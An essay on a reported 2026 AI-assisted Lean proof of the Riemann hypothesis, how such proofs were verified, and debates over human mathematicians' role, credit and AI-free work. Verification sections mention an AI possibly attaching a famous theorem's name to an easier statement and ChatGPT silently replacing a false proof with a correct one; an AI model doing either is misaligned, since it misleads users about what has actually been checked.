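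Riemann thought his hypothesis was very likely true but did not pursue a proof, because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose. According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), computers had since confirmed it for the first 12 trillion zeros, and almost nobody thought it was false. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that thousands of published results assume it.

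A proof turns those results into theorems at once, whether or not anyone understands it. In 1984, for example, Guy Robin showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about divisors: for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

e^γ · n · log log n,

where γ is about 0.577. The inequality just fails at 5,040 itself, whose divisors add up to 19,344, while the bound is about 19,237. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalization to get Robin's inequality in Lean within two days. Someone who needs the inequality can now use it without knowing how Alpöge's argument works.

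Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions that govern primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes ending in 7. Mathematicians often use the same name for statements about wider families of functions. The proof does not cover those statements, so results that assumed them are still conditional.

### Six weeks with Claude

In August, Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic reported that it did prove that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the argument and wrote a short note for experts. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters were still predicting a full proof around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

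Alpöge, a number theorist, had been working with Claude for months, but the dated steps in his announcement run only from 6 October to 16 November. Mowshowitz attributes the first step to OpenAI's release that day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports, summarizing Quanta Magazine, that Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

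The argument builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for curves over finite fields, where a version of the hypothesis had already been proved. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructs a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, in the sense that (x − 1)² is zero twice at x = 1. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it is zero 50 times over at each solution, the equation has at most 20 solutions.

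Differentiation detects repeated zeros, since (x − 1)² and its derivative, 2(x − 1), are both zero at x = 1. But nobody knows a good way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says he was combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have √X links, or a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

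This is one participant's account, and his employer sells Claude. Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that Alpöge has perhaps been better than anyone else at getting new theorems out of AI. Calegari doesn't know how much of this comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power, but he thinks both surely contribute.

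Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three stages. The first proves that a certain combination of sums over primes stays below a bound only slightly higher than √x throughout a series of ever later windows. A window that starts at 10,000, for example, ends at 1,000,000. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line would contradict that bound. The third uses symmetry to rule out zeros to the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which uses the theta lifts.

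Alpöge published only the code because he thought posting an unreadable "travesty of 'slop'" would be inappropriate. He wrote in a footnote to his announcement that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, and news reports around the world repeated the figure. According to Maier, Thomas Bloom told reporters that the length surprised him more than the theorem did. On 23 November Alpöge admitted that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of the proof will turn out to be unnecessary.

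Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown it away. He thinks Conrad's view belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it. A commenter on his blog adds that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either. The comparison is imperfect, because each part of the classification was understood by the people who wrote it.

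### Buzzard's four questions

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on 12 November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers them one by one.

Buzzard asks first whether the formal statement matches the one mathematicians have in mind. Here the answer was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts in both Lean and number theory had vetted it. It fits in three lines:

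```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))
    (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because ζ is infinite there, but Lean has to assign ζ(1) some finite value.

The next step is to check that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process every file without an error. This can be hard. When Anthropic sent Buzzard its 13 million lines on Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Alpöge's archive has 175,187 files and, according to Maier, no comments. Dozens of people compiled it within a day.

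Code that compiles may not prove what it appears to prove. For example, an AI system could give the name "RiemannHypothesis" to an easier statement. The volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that takes the statement of the hypothesis directly from Mathlib, and used two independent programs to confirm that this statement was identical to the one Alpöge had proved.

Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a mistake in Lean's kernel. This is a reasonable worry, since Lean's developers had published an account of such a bug at the start of August. Volunteers ran the proof through several other kernels, written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent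 kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend and found no errors.

The communities declared "full confidence" on 21 November, although a few of the longest runs were still running the next morning. The remaining risk was already tiny, because several unrelated programs would all have had to accept the same false proof.

### What still needs a person

People had to answer Buzzard's first question, because a kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The three-line statement depends on Mathlib's definition of ζ, and a plausible definition could have made it false. Suppose Mathlib had defined ζ by the infinite sum alone. Lean assigns the value 0 to a sum that does not converge, so every s for which that happens would have counted as a zero, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been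 false. Only someone who knows both Lean's conventions and some number theory is likely to notice this.

The reading takes much longer for other theorems. Buzzard reports that the statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

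He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom proved it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would compile. But a proof could still compile if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would still be true, only weaker than people thought.

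Buzzard found a simpler problem in OpenAI's October release. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

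AI could do more of this reading, though an early attempt went badly. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, and had relied mainly on other AI systems to check the translations' accuracy. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes a Lean user who looked through one of the books and could not find a single accurately translated statement. Models have improved since then, and may soon read definitions more carefully than people do. People would still decide what the definitions are supposed to mean, but for a statement as old as Riemann's they mostly did that long ago.

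### A checked theorem with an unchecked paper

Someone who knows that Lean has accepted a theorem may also assume that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues explain why it may not be. They gave ChatGPT a true statement with a false proof, and asked it to put the proof into Lean. The statement was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1,

and the false proof factored the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The mistake shows up at x = 0, where the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a Lean proof that compiled. A user who didn't read it would have thought that Lean had confirmed the false argument.

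Something similar happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A lemma in the written paper bounds the derivatives of one function by those of another, and needs four more derivatives of the second function than of the first. The closest result in the Lean files needs five more. The Lean proof also has a different bound on the effect of the pressure, and reaches it by a different argument.

Neither discrepancy casts doubt on the theorem, since the Lean proof is valid by itself. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, either. The extra derivative may not matter much, because the functions have derivatives of every order. But anyone who wants to reuse the written lemma has to check it by hand.

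Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general limit on translation. A textbook might define a number as the smallest one with some property when no number has that property. Lean can return 0 in such a case, so any theorem about "the number" compiles even though the original sentence was meaningless. No computer program can detect every case like this, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. This doesn't show that people are better at it, since nobody has a method for deciding every such case either. The limit has little bearing on ordinary papers, whose authors usually know that the objects they define exist.

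Torres points out that Alpöge's proof at first avoided the difficulty because it had no written version to compare. The difficulty returned as soon as people started writing guides.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The guides and shorter versions came quickly:

| Date in November | Work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Alpöge's Lean proof | about 17 million lines |
| 21 | Rubinstein's guide, first version | 164 pages |
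| 22 | Rubinstein's guide, second version | 265 pages |
| 25 | Sernau's Lean proof, readable edition | about 300,000 lines |
| 25 | Sernau's Lean proof, compact edition | about 76,000 lines |
| by 30 | Adriazola's account | 73 pages |
| by 30 | Rubinstein's outline of the shortened proof | 45 pages |

Luke Sernau produced the compact edition with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original and proves the same five theorems. On 26 November it passed a comparison with the official statements and a check by six kernels, which together took five hours. Alpöge's prediction of a massive simplification came true for the code within five days.

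Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote his guide with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and labels it a working draft. He wanted it to read like classical analytic number theory. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from the existing literature. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, and works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

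The theorem has a complete Lean proof, so these thirteen gaps leave only the explanation incomplete. They come in the first stage of the argument, where nearly all the difficulty is. Someone who studied the 265 pages would learn how the Riemann hypothesis follows from thirteen statements that the pages don't prove. To be sure that the written statements match what the Lean code proves, the reader would have to compare the two, as Bastounis and colleagues did for Navier–Stokes.

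McBurnett lists several other efforts. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a readable account that states exactly which steps are assumed without proof. Naskręcki's atlas links each part of the argument to the Lean code. Axiom extended the method to similar functions for families of number fields, but its result still depends on three published theorems whose proofs are not yet part of the formalization.

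Mathematicians have been slower to understand the proof. On 24 November The Register quoted Buzzard as saying, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Tao ranked it last among the results of 20 November, behind the two on fluids. One obstacle is the proof's breadth. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and few people, if any, know all of that well.

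Axiom's extension challenges the argument that understanding matters because it leads to further results. The company applied the method to new cases within ten days, before anyone could fully explain why it had worked on the old one. Alpöge had expected such an extension, so it was probably one of the easier next steps. Applying the ideas to a distant problem would be a better test. Pagel thinks the code must contain new connections between different parts of mathematics, but says that "no one knows where or what".

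### Masullo's 940 pages

On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had been working on the problem for more than a decade, according to Landymore, and Conrad had been reading the manuscript for months. Vakil had planned to release it about a year later, and Masullo said it was far from ready.

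About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the manuscript. Calegari did not trust such reports on their own, because ChatGPT often presents an easily fixable error as a serious one. He also disliked the press's story of a battle between humans and machines, and thought this manuscript was a poor choice to represent the human side.

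A public project then examined the manuscript more systematically. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, about one every three pages. Many of these may be misprints, and a few may be translation errors of the kind Bastounis and colleagues describe. More importantly, the project found that the whole argument depends on a single step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

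Robin's inequality shows the problem with that. It is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so a long paper could correctly derive the hypothesis from it, but would only restate the problem if it assumed the inequality without proof. Masullo's step is now known to be true because the hypothesis is a theorem, but using Alpöge's theorem to fill the gap would make the argument circular. The manuscript may still contain good ideas, and a proof of that step by other means would complete it.

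McBurnett is probably right that no journal could have matched the speed and depth of this review. Finding a gap like the one in Wiles's proof used to take a specialist's careful reading, but here the agents did much of that work within ten days. Besides listing mistakes, they showed that everything depends on one step, so a reader of the review learns something about how the manuscript works.

### Explaining and understanding

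Tao, Etingof and Gerovitch hope that credit will move from finding proofs to explaining them, and McBurnett thinks this shift began in the days after the Riemann announcement. But his own examples make it hard to believe the shift will last, because AI drafted the long guides and helped shorten the code. If mathematicians stop admiring theorems because machines can produce them, they will have the same reason to stop admiring explanations.

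Until now, a good exposition was evidence that its author understood the subject, because writing one required understanding. Rubinstein's first 164 pages appeared a day after the announcement, too soon for anyone to have mastered the proof. He doesn't claim to have done so, and describes the guide as an aid to studying the proof. He had the text before he had mastered the material, and could use it to learn. People who judge mathematicians by their work may soon find an exposition as weak a sign of understanding as a theorem.

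The claim that understanding is the lasting human task therefore combines two tasks that used to go together. The first is producing an explanation, and AI already does a good part of this, though it left out the hardest steps in November. The second is understanding the proof, which no machine can do for a person, just as a translator can't learn French for a client. Like Collas's point about the journey, this is partly true by definition, and it doesn't show whether understanding the proof is worth the effort.

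In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales cares that mathematics is consistent, and reliable enough to support science and civilization. By that standard, the Riemann proof had provided nearly all its value by 21 November. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman of the Université du Québec à Montréal takes nearly the opposite view. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

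Friedman's standard, by which nobody yet knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true, is too strict as an account of knowledge. It would mean that Thurston didn't know the well-known theorems he cited without reading their proofs. Friedman's remark makes more sense as a description of what he wants from mathematics, which is to see for himself that the theorem is true. A better kernel or a better guide won't give him that unless he works through the proof.

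An AI system can check that a guide is accurate, but at least for now, people are also needed to find out whether readers can learn from it. Rubinstein could ask readers to put the guide away and say what would go wrong if the chain of theta lifts were much shorter, or to work out a case that he had not covered. He could use their answers to decide which parts to rewrite. Mathematicians would then be useful as readers, even if they wrote less. This work would not employ many of them, and it would exist only if somebody wanted to read the guide.

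So explaining proofs would give mathematicians a purpose that other people depend on, but AI is taking over much of that work. Mathematicians can still find purpose in understanding a proof themselves, which AI cannot take over. Other people have less need of that understanding, because someone who finally understands the Riemann proof may have little to tell colleagues that they could not get from a machine.

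Alpöge thinks there is more to contribute. He sees the problem's difficulty as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and thinks the hypothesis might be easy to prove once somebody finds them. That search would be a form of canonicalization, and it would matter to everyone who uses number theory. People might still lead it, because AI hasn't yet shown that it can find concepts of that quality. But the code shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, so people may not lead the search for long.

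Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal and that they are not in a race to prove something by pressing buttons, so he has a reason to study the proof even though he didn't find it first. He ends his post with "Now the work on RH can begin." The prime numbers are as interesting as before, and anyone curious about them has a new proof to learn from. Whether that curiosity can sustain years of hard study when a machine already has the answers is a question about people's motives.

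## Chess and Go after computers won, and mathematics kept free of AI

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and people still study chess. Mathematicians often mention this when they want reassurance. Tristan Buckmaster called OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in his September statement, according to Scientific American. If the comparison holds, mathematicians can expect to keep enjoying their work even if AI always does it better.

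### Many players, few professionals

Chess.com, one of several large chess websites, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020. Averre (2026) reports in *Chess is booming* that the site now has more than 277 million members, who played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Many members may have stopped playing long ago, so the number of games is better evidence of how much people play.

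Averre attributes the boom to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*, none of which has anything to do with how well computers play. The figures therefore show that unbeatable programs did not put people off chess, but they do not show that the programs attracted anyone.

Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion who is now deputy president of the International Chess Federation, told Averre that many of the newcomers have never been inside a chess club and hardly any buy chess books. They play a couple of games a day on their phones. He thinks they still want to know who is "the best player on the planet", which the world championship settles. He clearly means the best human player, since any good chess program would beat the champion.

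Timur Turlov, the federation's president, thinks chess could attract more viewers, but that broadcasts bore casual fans, who can't tell what the players are worried about. He wants AI programs, which already play better than grandmasters, to display threats on the board as they arise so that more people enjoy watching grandmasters play.

The money in chess goes to very few players. The world championship match between Javokhir Sindorov and Gukesh Dommaraju, which began in Geneva on 22 November 2026, has a prize fund of $2.5 million, including $200,000 for each game won, according to *Sindorov* (2026), a report by the Uzbek news agency UZA. Magnus Carlsen won $1,455,276 from 16 events in 2025, and Firstpost reports that no other player won more than $1 million. In 2024, only 17 players won more than $100,000, according to The Bridge. One of them, Arjun Erigaisi, had a rating that few people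 have ever reached and won about $120,000 from nine events.

These figures exclude the money players earn from coaching, sponsorship and online video. But chess offers much more comfort to people who fear losing mathematics as a hobby than to those who fear losing it as a job, because almost none of the many thousands of research mathematicians at universities has an audience that would pay to watch.

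### What Go professionals learned from AlphaGo

Go is played with black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who surrounds more territory wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee said afterwards that the match had made him question human creativity and realize that he "must study Go more".

The Go player Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, at the age of 36. According to a BBC report that Danaher and Nyholm (2020) cite in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, he saw no point in continuing because he could not compete with the machines and would not be at the top even if he became the number one player.

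Other Go professionals carried on, and their play improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position, KataGo, a program stronger than any human, chose its own move and estimated the chances of winning after that move and after the human's, using 10,000 simulated lines of play per move. Each human move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the human's gave 52%, the human move scored 97.

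For 66 years the scores barely changed. After AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs in 2017, they rose by about 0.6 percentage points a move. Each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so weak moves reduced a professional's winning chances by roughly 18 fewer percentage points per game. Their opponents had improved too, so professionals as a group won no more often than before.

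The professionals also became more original. In each game, Shin and colleagues looked for the first move that led to a sequence nobody had played before. Until 2016 these moves came later and later, as expected when the record of past games grows, but then they started to come earlier. The new moves also improved, scoring less than 0.1 points below other moves after 2016, compared with about 0.6 points below before.

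Memorizing the programs' moves probably doesn't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the scores of the rest had still risen. Scores also rose for moves 21 to 50, where players could hardly have memorized the right replies, because by move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before. The rise in originality hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 program-generated moves to the record, as if they had been available before 2016.

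The study compares professional play before and after AI, with no control group of professionals who lacked access to it. Shin and colleagues accept that they have not shown that originality caused the improvement. But after 66 years of little change, it would be a strange coincidence if something other than the programs had changed professional play just then.

Go programs give moves and winning chances without explanation, but professionals still got ideas from them. That should encourage anyone who faces 17 million lines of Lean. But Go professionals had two advantages over mathematicians. They could try any move and immediately see how good it was, whereas Lean only confirms that a step is valid. They also had a pressing reason to study, because their next opponent was studying too.

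### Choosing the harder way

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known account of why people play games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there by hand, but accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no golf.

On this account, a better machine takes nothing away from the player. Someone who has already refused to carry the ball loses nothing when a robot can carry it faster. Chess players likewise agree not to look at the programs on their phones that would tell them the best move.

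Suits explains what a game is, but not why playing one is worthwhile. In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka argues that achieving something difficult is good in itself, even when the goal is trivial. The value depends on how much the person has to plan and fit together. A chess player may give up a pawn to open a line for a rook, so that ten moves later the rook can support an attack on the king. Checkmate has no value outside the game, but the player has made a complicated plan work.

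In her book *Achievement*, Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that leads to a result, where the person brings the result about competently and understands well enough how the effort produces it. By difficulty, she means the effort required. The definition covers both games and more useful activities. It excludes winning a lottery or getting a proof of a lemma by asking GPT-6 Astra, but proving the same lemma unaided would count, even if the machine could have done it easily.

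Some mathematicians already see their work as play. According to Boston Review, Pierre Deligne, who won the Abel Prize, chose mathematics when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Suits, Hurka and Bradford give good reasons to think that the play can survive, but they don't address whether people could still earn a living from it.

### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm are less hopeful about work. They adapt Bradford's account and judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how far the person produced it by something other than luck, how much effort, time or training it took, and whether the person chose to do it. All four are matters of degree. Danaher and Nyholm don't treat effort as essential, for instance, because Mozart may have composed an opera more easily than a lesser composer without achieving less.

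Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation usually reduces the first three. A worker who once made cars may now maintain the robots that make them. The job still matters, but the worker contributes less to the valuable result and probably uses less skill. They call this loss an "achievement gap". They think people who direct machines also lose something, but less than people who maintain machines or take orders from them. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, built a program that beat Lee, but they did not find its winning moves and often could not have explained them.

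The people behind the AI proofs of 2026 fit this description quite well. Levent Alpöge, who guided Claude towards the Riemann hypothesis, can claim much more of an achievement than someone who typed a single prompt, but less than if he had found the whole proof himself. Sanjeev Khanna and his colleagues did useful and skilled work on their spanning-tree algorithm, but they did not come up with the part they would once have been proudest of.

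In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes a weak version of this argument from a strong one. The mathematicians' experience supports the weak version, which is that automation may create achievement gaps. Whether people achieve less overall also depends on what they do instead. A mathematician who no longer spends months on routine lemmas might attempt something harder.

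Danaher and Nyholm open their paper with Lee's case, but it does not fit their argument. They describe his 18 world titles as neither good nor bad for the world, but still achievements because they showed his excellence. A nineteenth title in 2020 would have met their four conditions just as well. He would have beaten the same kind of opponents by his own skill, after the same training, and by choice. AlphaGo took away his knowledge that no person or machine played better. Most professionals never had that knowledge, which may be why they found it easier to continue.

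### Where mathematics differs from a game

The existence of stronger programs doesn't affect a chess game between two people, but a machine may solve a mathematical problem before the person working on it does. Each chess game is also a new contest, whereas once someone has proved a theorem, nobody else can get credit for proving it first.

The results of games and proofs also have different uses. Nobody outside chess needs to know who won a game, so fans care about the players. People who use Robin's inequality about divisors need only know that it is true. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that factory workers could add hand carving to machine-made furniture, since some buyers will pay for it, but customers seem unlikely to pay extra for a lemma proved by hand.

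Part of mathematics is already a sport and, like chess, can continue after machines surpass people. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, hundreds of teenagers spend two days on six problems that the organizers have already solved. They compete with one another under supervision, and a medal shows what they can do unaided. Research has been different because people expected its results to be new.

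### Climbing beside a cable car

Asking whether it can still be an achievement to prove what a machine has proved is much like asking whether it can be an achievement to climb a mountain that has a cable car. In 1955 a cable car opened to the Aiguille du Midi, a peak of 3,842 metres above Chamonix in the French Alps. Gaston Rébuffat and Maurice Baquet made the first ascent of the peak's south face in 1956, by a route that climbers still admire. Today climbers usually ride the cable car up, walk down to the foot of the face and climb back up.

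Climbers want to reach the top by climbing. Suits counted mountaineering as a game because a climber would turn down an easier way up. Choosing a harder route would be absurd if climbers only wanted to reach the top. Danaher and Nyholm warn that nobody deserves more praise for making a task arbitrarily harder, and a doctor who climbed the south face to treat an injured tourist would deserve no extra praise for taking that route.

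The same distinction applies to a theorem. Someone who needs Robin's inequality for another proof should take it from Lean. Someone who wants to work out for themselves why the sum of a number's divisors can't exceed the bound has a different aim, which the machine's proof doesn't fulfil. If they succeed, they have done something difficult competently, which is all that Bradford requires for an achievement.

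They have still lost something compared with the first prover, because part of the value of the first proof was that nobody had known the answer. By Danaher and Nyholm's first test, a second proof is a smaller achievement unless it adds something, as it sometimes does. Rébuffat and Baquet found a new route up a known summit, and Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass similarly found an elementary refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

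Someone who reads a proof can no longer discover it for themselves, whereas a climber who takes the cable car up a mountain can still climb it later and find it just as hard. To keep a famous problem as a challenge, a mathematician would have to avoid seeing the proof, and colleagues would have to avoid mentioning it.

Mathematicians can also work on questions that no one has yet given to an AI. Someone who proves a new lemma unaided is the first to prove it, even if the result is minor, though anyone could probably have had an AI prove it for a few dollars. Hurka's argument still applies, because the work is just as hard. But no theory of games can satisfy the many people who spend years on a proof and want it to be needed as well as hard.

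In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) says that mathematicians used to think of themselves as mountain climbers but may soon be miners, digging alongside AI machines or competing with them. Miners care about what they dig up, and those with bigger machines get more of it. If mathematicians want to remain climbers, they will probably have to agree on when not to use AI.

### The case for total opposition

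Max Weinreich has proposed the strictest agreement of this kind. He specializes in algebraic dynamics and was due to join Baruch College in New York this autumn, according to *News, rumors, gossip*, a newsletter that welcomed his essay, *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*. He drafted the essay in late July and revised it in September, after the Navier–Stokes announcement.

Weinreich starts with an ordinary paper on matroids, a subject within combinatorics, which Ronnie Cheng finished in June. Before releasing it, Cheng gave the problem to Danus, an AI system that writes whole papers. Danus had no access to Cheng's work but produced an equivalent proof. Weinreich finds this more alarming than a famous counterexample, because most mathematicians build their careers on papers like Cheng's.

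He mainly argues that mathematicians have always valued doing mathematics above having the results. They are invited to speak about their latest result, regardless of its importance, and graduate students largely choose their own problems. He compares mathematicians to athletes, whose job is to play their sport well, which is not quite the same as winning. A paper mattered because it certified that its author had done the work and understood it completely, and a paper written by AI certifies neither.

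Terence Tao hopes that people will get credit for explaining proofs instead. Weinreich replies that authors come to understand an argument by writing it, so someone who only reads and summarizes it won't understand it as deeply. He illustrates this with an old trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once, with white on one board and black on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The novice only relays moves between the grandmasters, but is sure to win one game and lose the other, or to draw both.

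Weinreich thinks this has already happened in mathematics. In July an AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial equations that had been open for more than a century. Tao posted an explanation of where the counterexample might have come from, and disclosed that much of the explanation also came from AI. The comparison is unfair to Tao, because he understood what he was passing on, while the novice could not have explained a single move. But it does show how hard it may become to tell from a piece of writing whether the person who wrote it understood it.

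Weinreich wants the profession to reward work done without AI. Departments would reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI and give AI-free papers more weight in tenure decisions. Institutions would fund prizes, grants and conferences devoted to what he calls natural mathematics. He also objects to using AI on ethical grounds, because he believes the AI companies are building something dangerous and using mathematics to advertise it. Tasmin Chu, whose essays Gamburd discusses, likewise wants mathematicians to stop working with the companies or testing their models.

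His strongest argument is against people who say mathematicians have no choice but to use AI. Mathematicians decide whom to hire and what to admire, so if using AI is the way to get ahead, that is partly their own doing. Chess supports him, since it survived because its organizers kept machines out of the contest. Kasparov promoted a version in which both players could consult computers, and played the first such match in 1998, but it never became nearly as popular as the ordinary game. Correspondence chess allows programs, and the great majority of games in its recent world championship finals have been draws.

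About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich in the six weeks after he first circulated the essay. In September more than 100 people founded the Association for Human Mathematics, which soon had about 700 members. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) places Weinreich at one extreme of a sharply divided profession and people who promote mathematics made entirely by AI at the other.

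### Barak's objections

Boaz Barak answers Weinreich in *Math after AI*. He sympathizes with the idea of mathematics as an art of human expression, and says that for a very long time his favourite activity was sitting and thinking in front of a blank sheet of paper. But Archimedes, Newton, Gauss and many other great mathematicians cared deeply about applications, and anyone who does can't ignore a discovery just because a machine made it. He concludes that a field that refused AI could not survive as an academic subject.

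The need for applications is a strong objection to keeping all of mathematics free of AI. An engineer who needs a theorem about fluids will use the best one available, whether or not AI proved it. If university mathematicians refused to learn about theorems proved by AI, engineers would ask someone else, and a government might reasonably question paying the mathematicians. The objection is weaker against reserving some posts for unaided work. Weinreich's proposals for departments would at least keep human mathematicians as a minority, who could leave applications to their colleagues.

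Barak also finds it unclear whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that depended on AI. A strict ban on such citations would soon be unworkable, because anything that uses the Riemann hypothesis would depend on Alpöge and Claude. But authors who avoid AI could still begin their theorems with "assuming the Riemann hypothesis", as mathematicians did for more than a century when they could not prove a theorem without it. Readers who accept the machine's proof could then treat those theorems as proved.

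Barak finally argues that chess is thriving and did not reject AI. Players do prepare with programs for months, as Go professionals do, and Shin and colleagues' results suggest that human play would be worse without them. But a player who consults a program during a game is cheating. Chess therefore gives both sides some support, suggesting that mathematicians would lose by refusing to learn from AI but could still value some work because people did it alone.

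A rule like the one in chess would be much harder to enforce in mathematics. Chess organizers can search players and watch them for the few hours a game lasts, but a proof may take two years, much of it at home. If departments reserved posts for people who did not use AI, they would also give candidates a reason to use it secretly. They could question candidates closely, but someone who had worked through an AI proof until every step was clear would answer as well as someone who had found it alone, so Weinreich would have to rely on people's word.

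Suits describes another danger at the end of *The Grasshopper*, where he imagines a society in which machines meet every need and computers hold the answers to all scientific questions. Some people ask to build houses and solve problems anyway, and they are happy, although they are only playing games. In time they can't bear to think of their work as a game. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better and that solved problems need solving again, and finally they ban the computers.

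Weinreich could reply that his case doesn't depend on any such illusion. People who solve a solved problem may simply want to understand it themselves, which Collas argues no machine can do for them. This is a good reply as long as they admit that this is their aim. It is harder to make in a grant application, because wanting to understand something oneself has never been enough to get funding.

Mathematicians need not all follow the same rule about using AI. Some climbers use bottled oxygen on Everest and others don't, and climbers can distinguish between the two because people generally report how they got up. If mathematicians are to admire unaided proofs in the same way, authors will have to state what help they had, and readers will have to be able to believe them.

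## The Leiden Declaration: who counts as an author and what should earn credit

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), published on 2 June, before Weinreich wrote his essay, is the profession's main attempt so far to put its values in writing. It recommends that authors disclose their use of AI and that only people count as authors. Two months after the declaration, OpenAI released ten proofs and argued that putting human names on them would be dishonest.

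### Sixteen people and 23 recommendations

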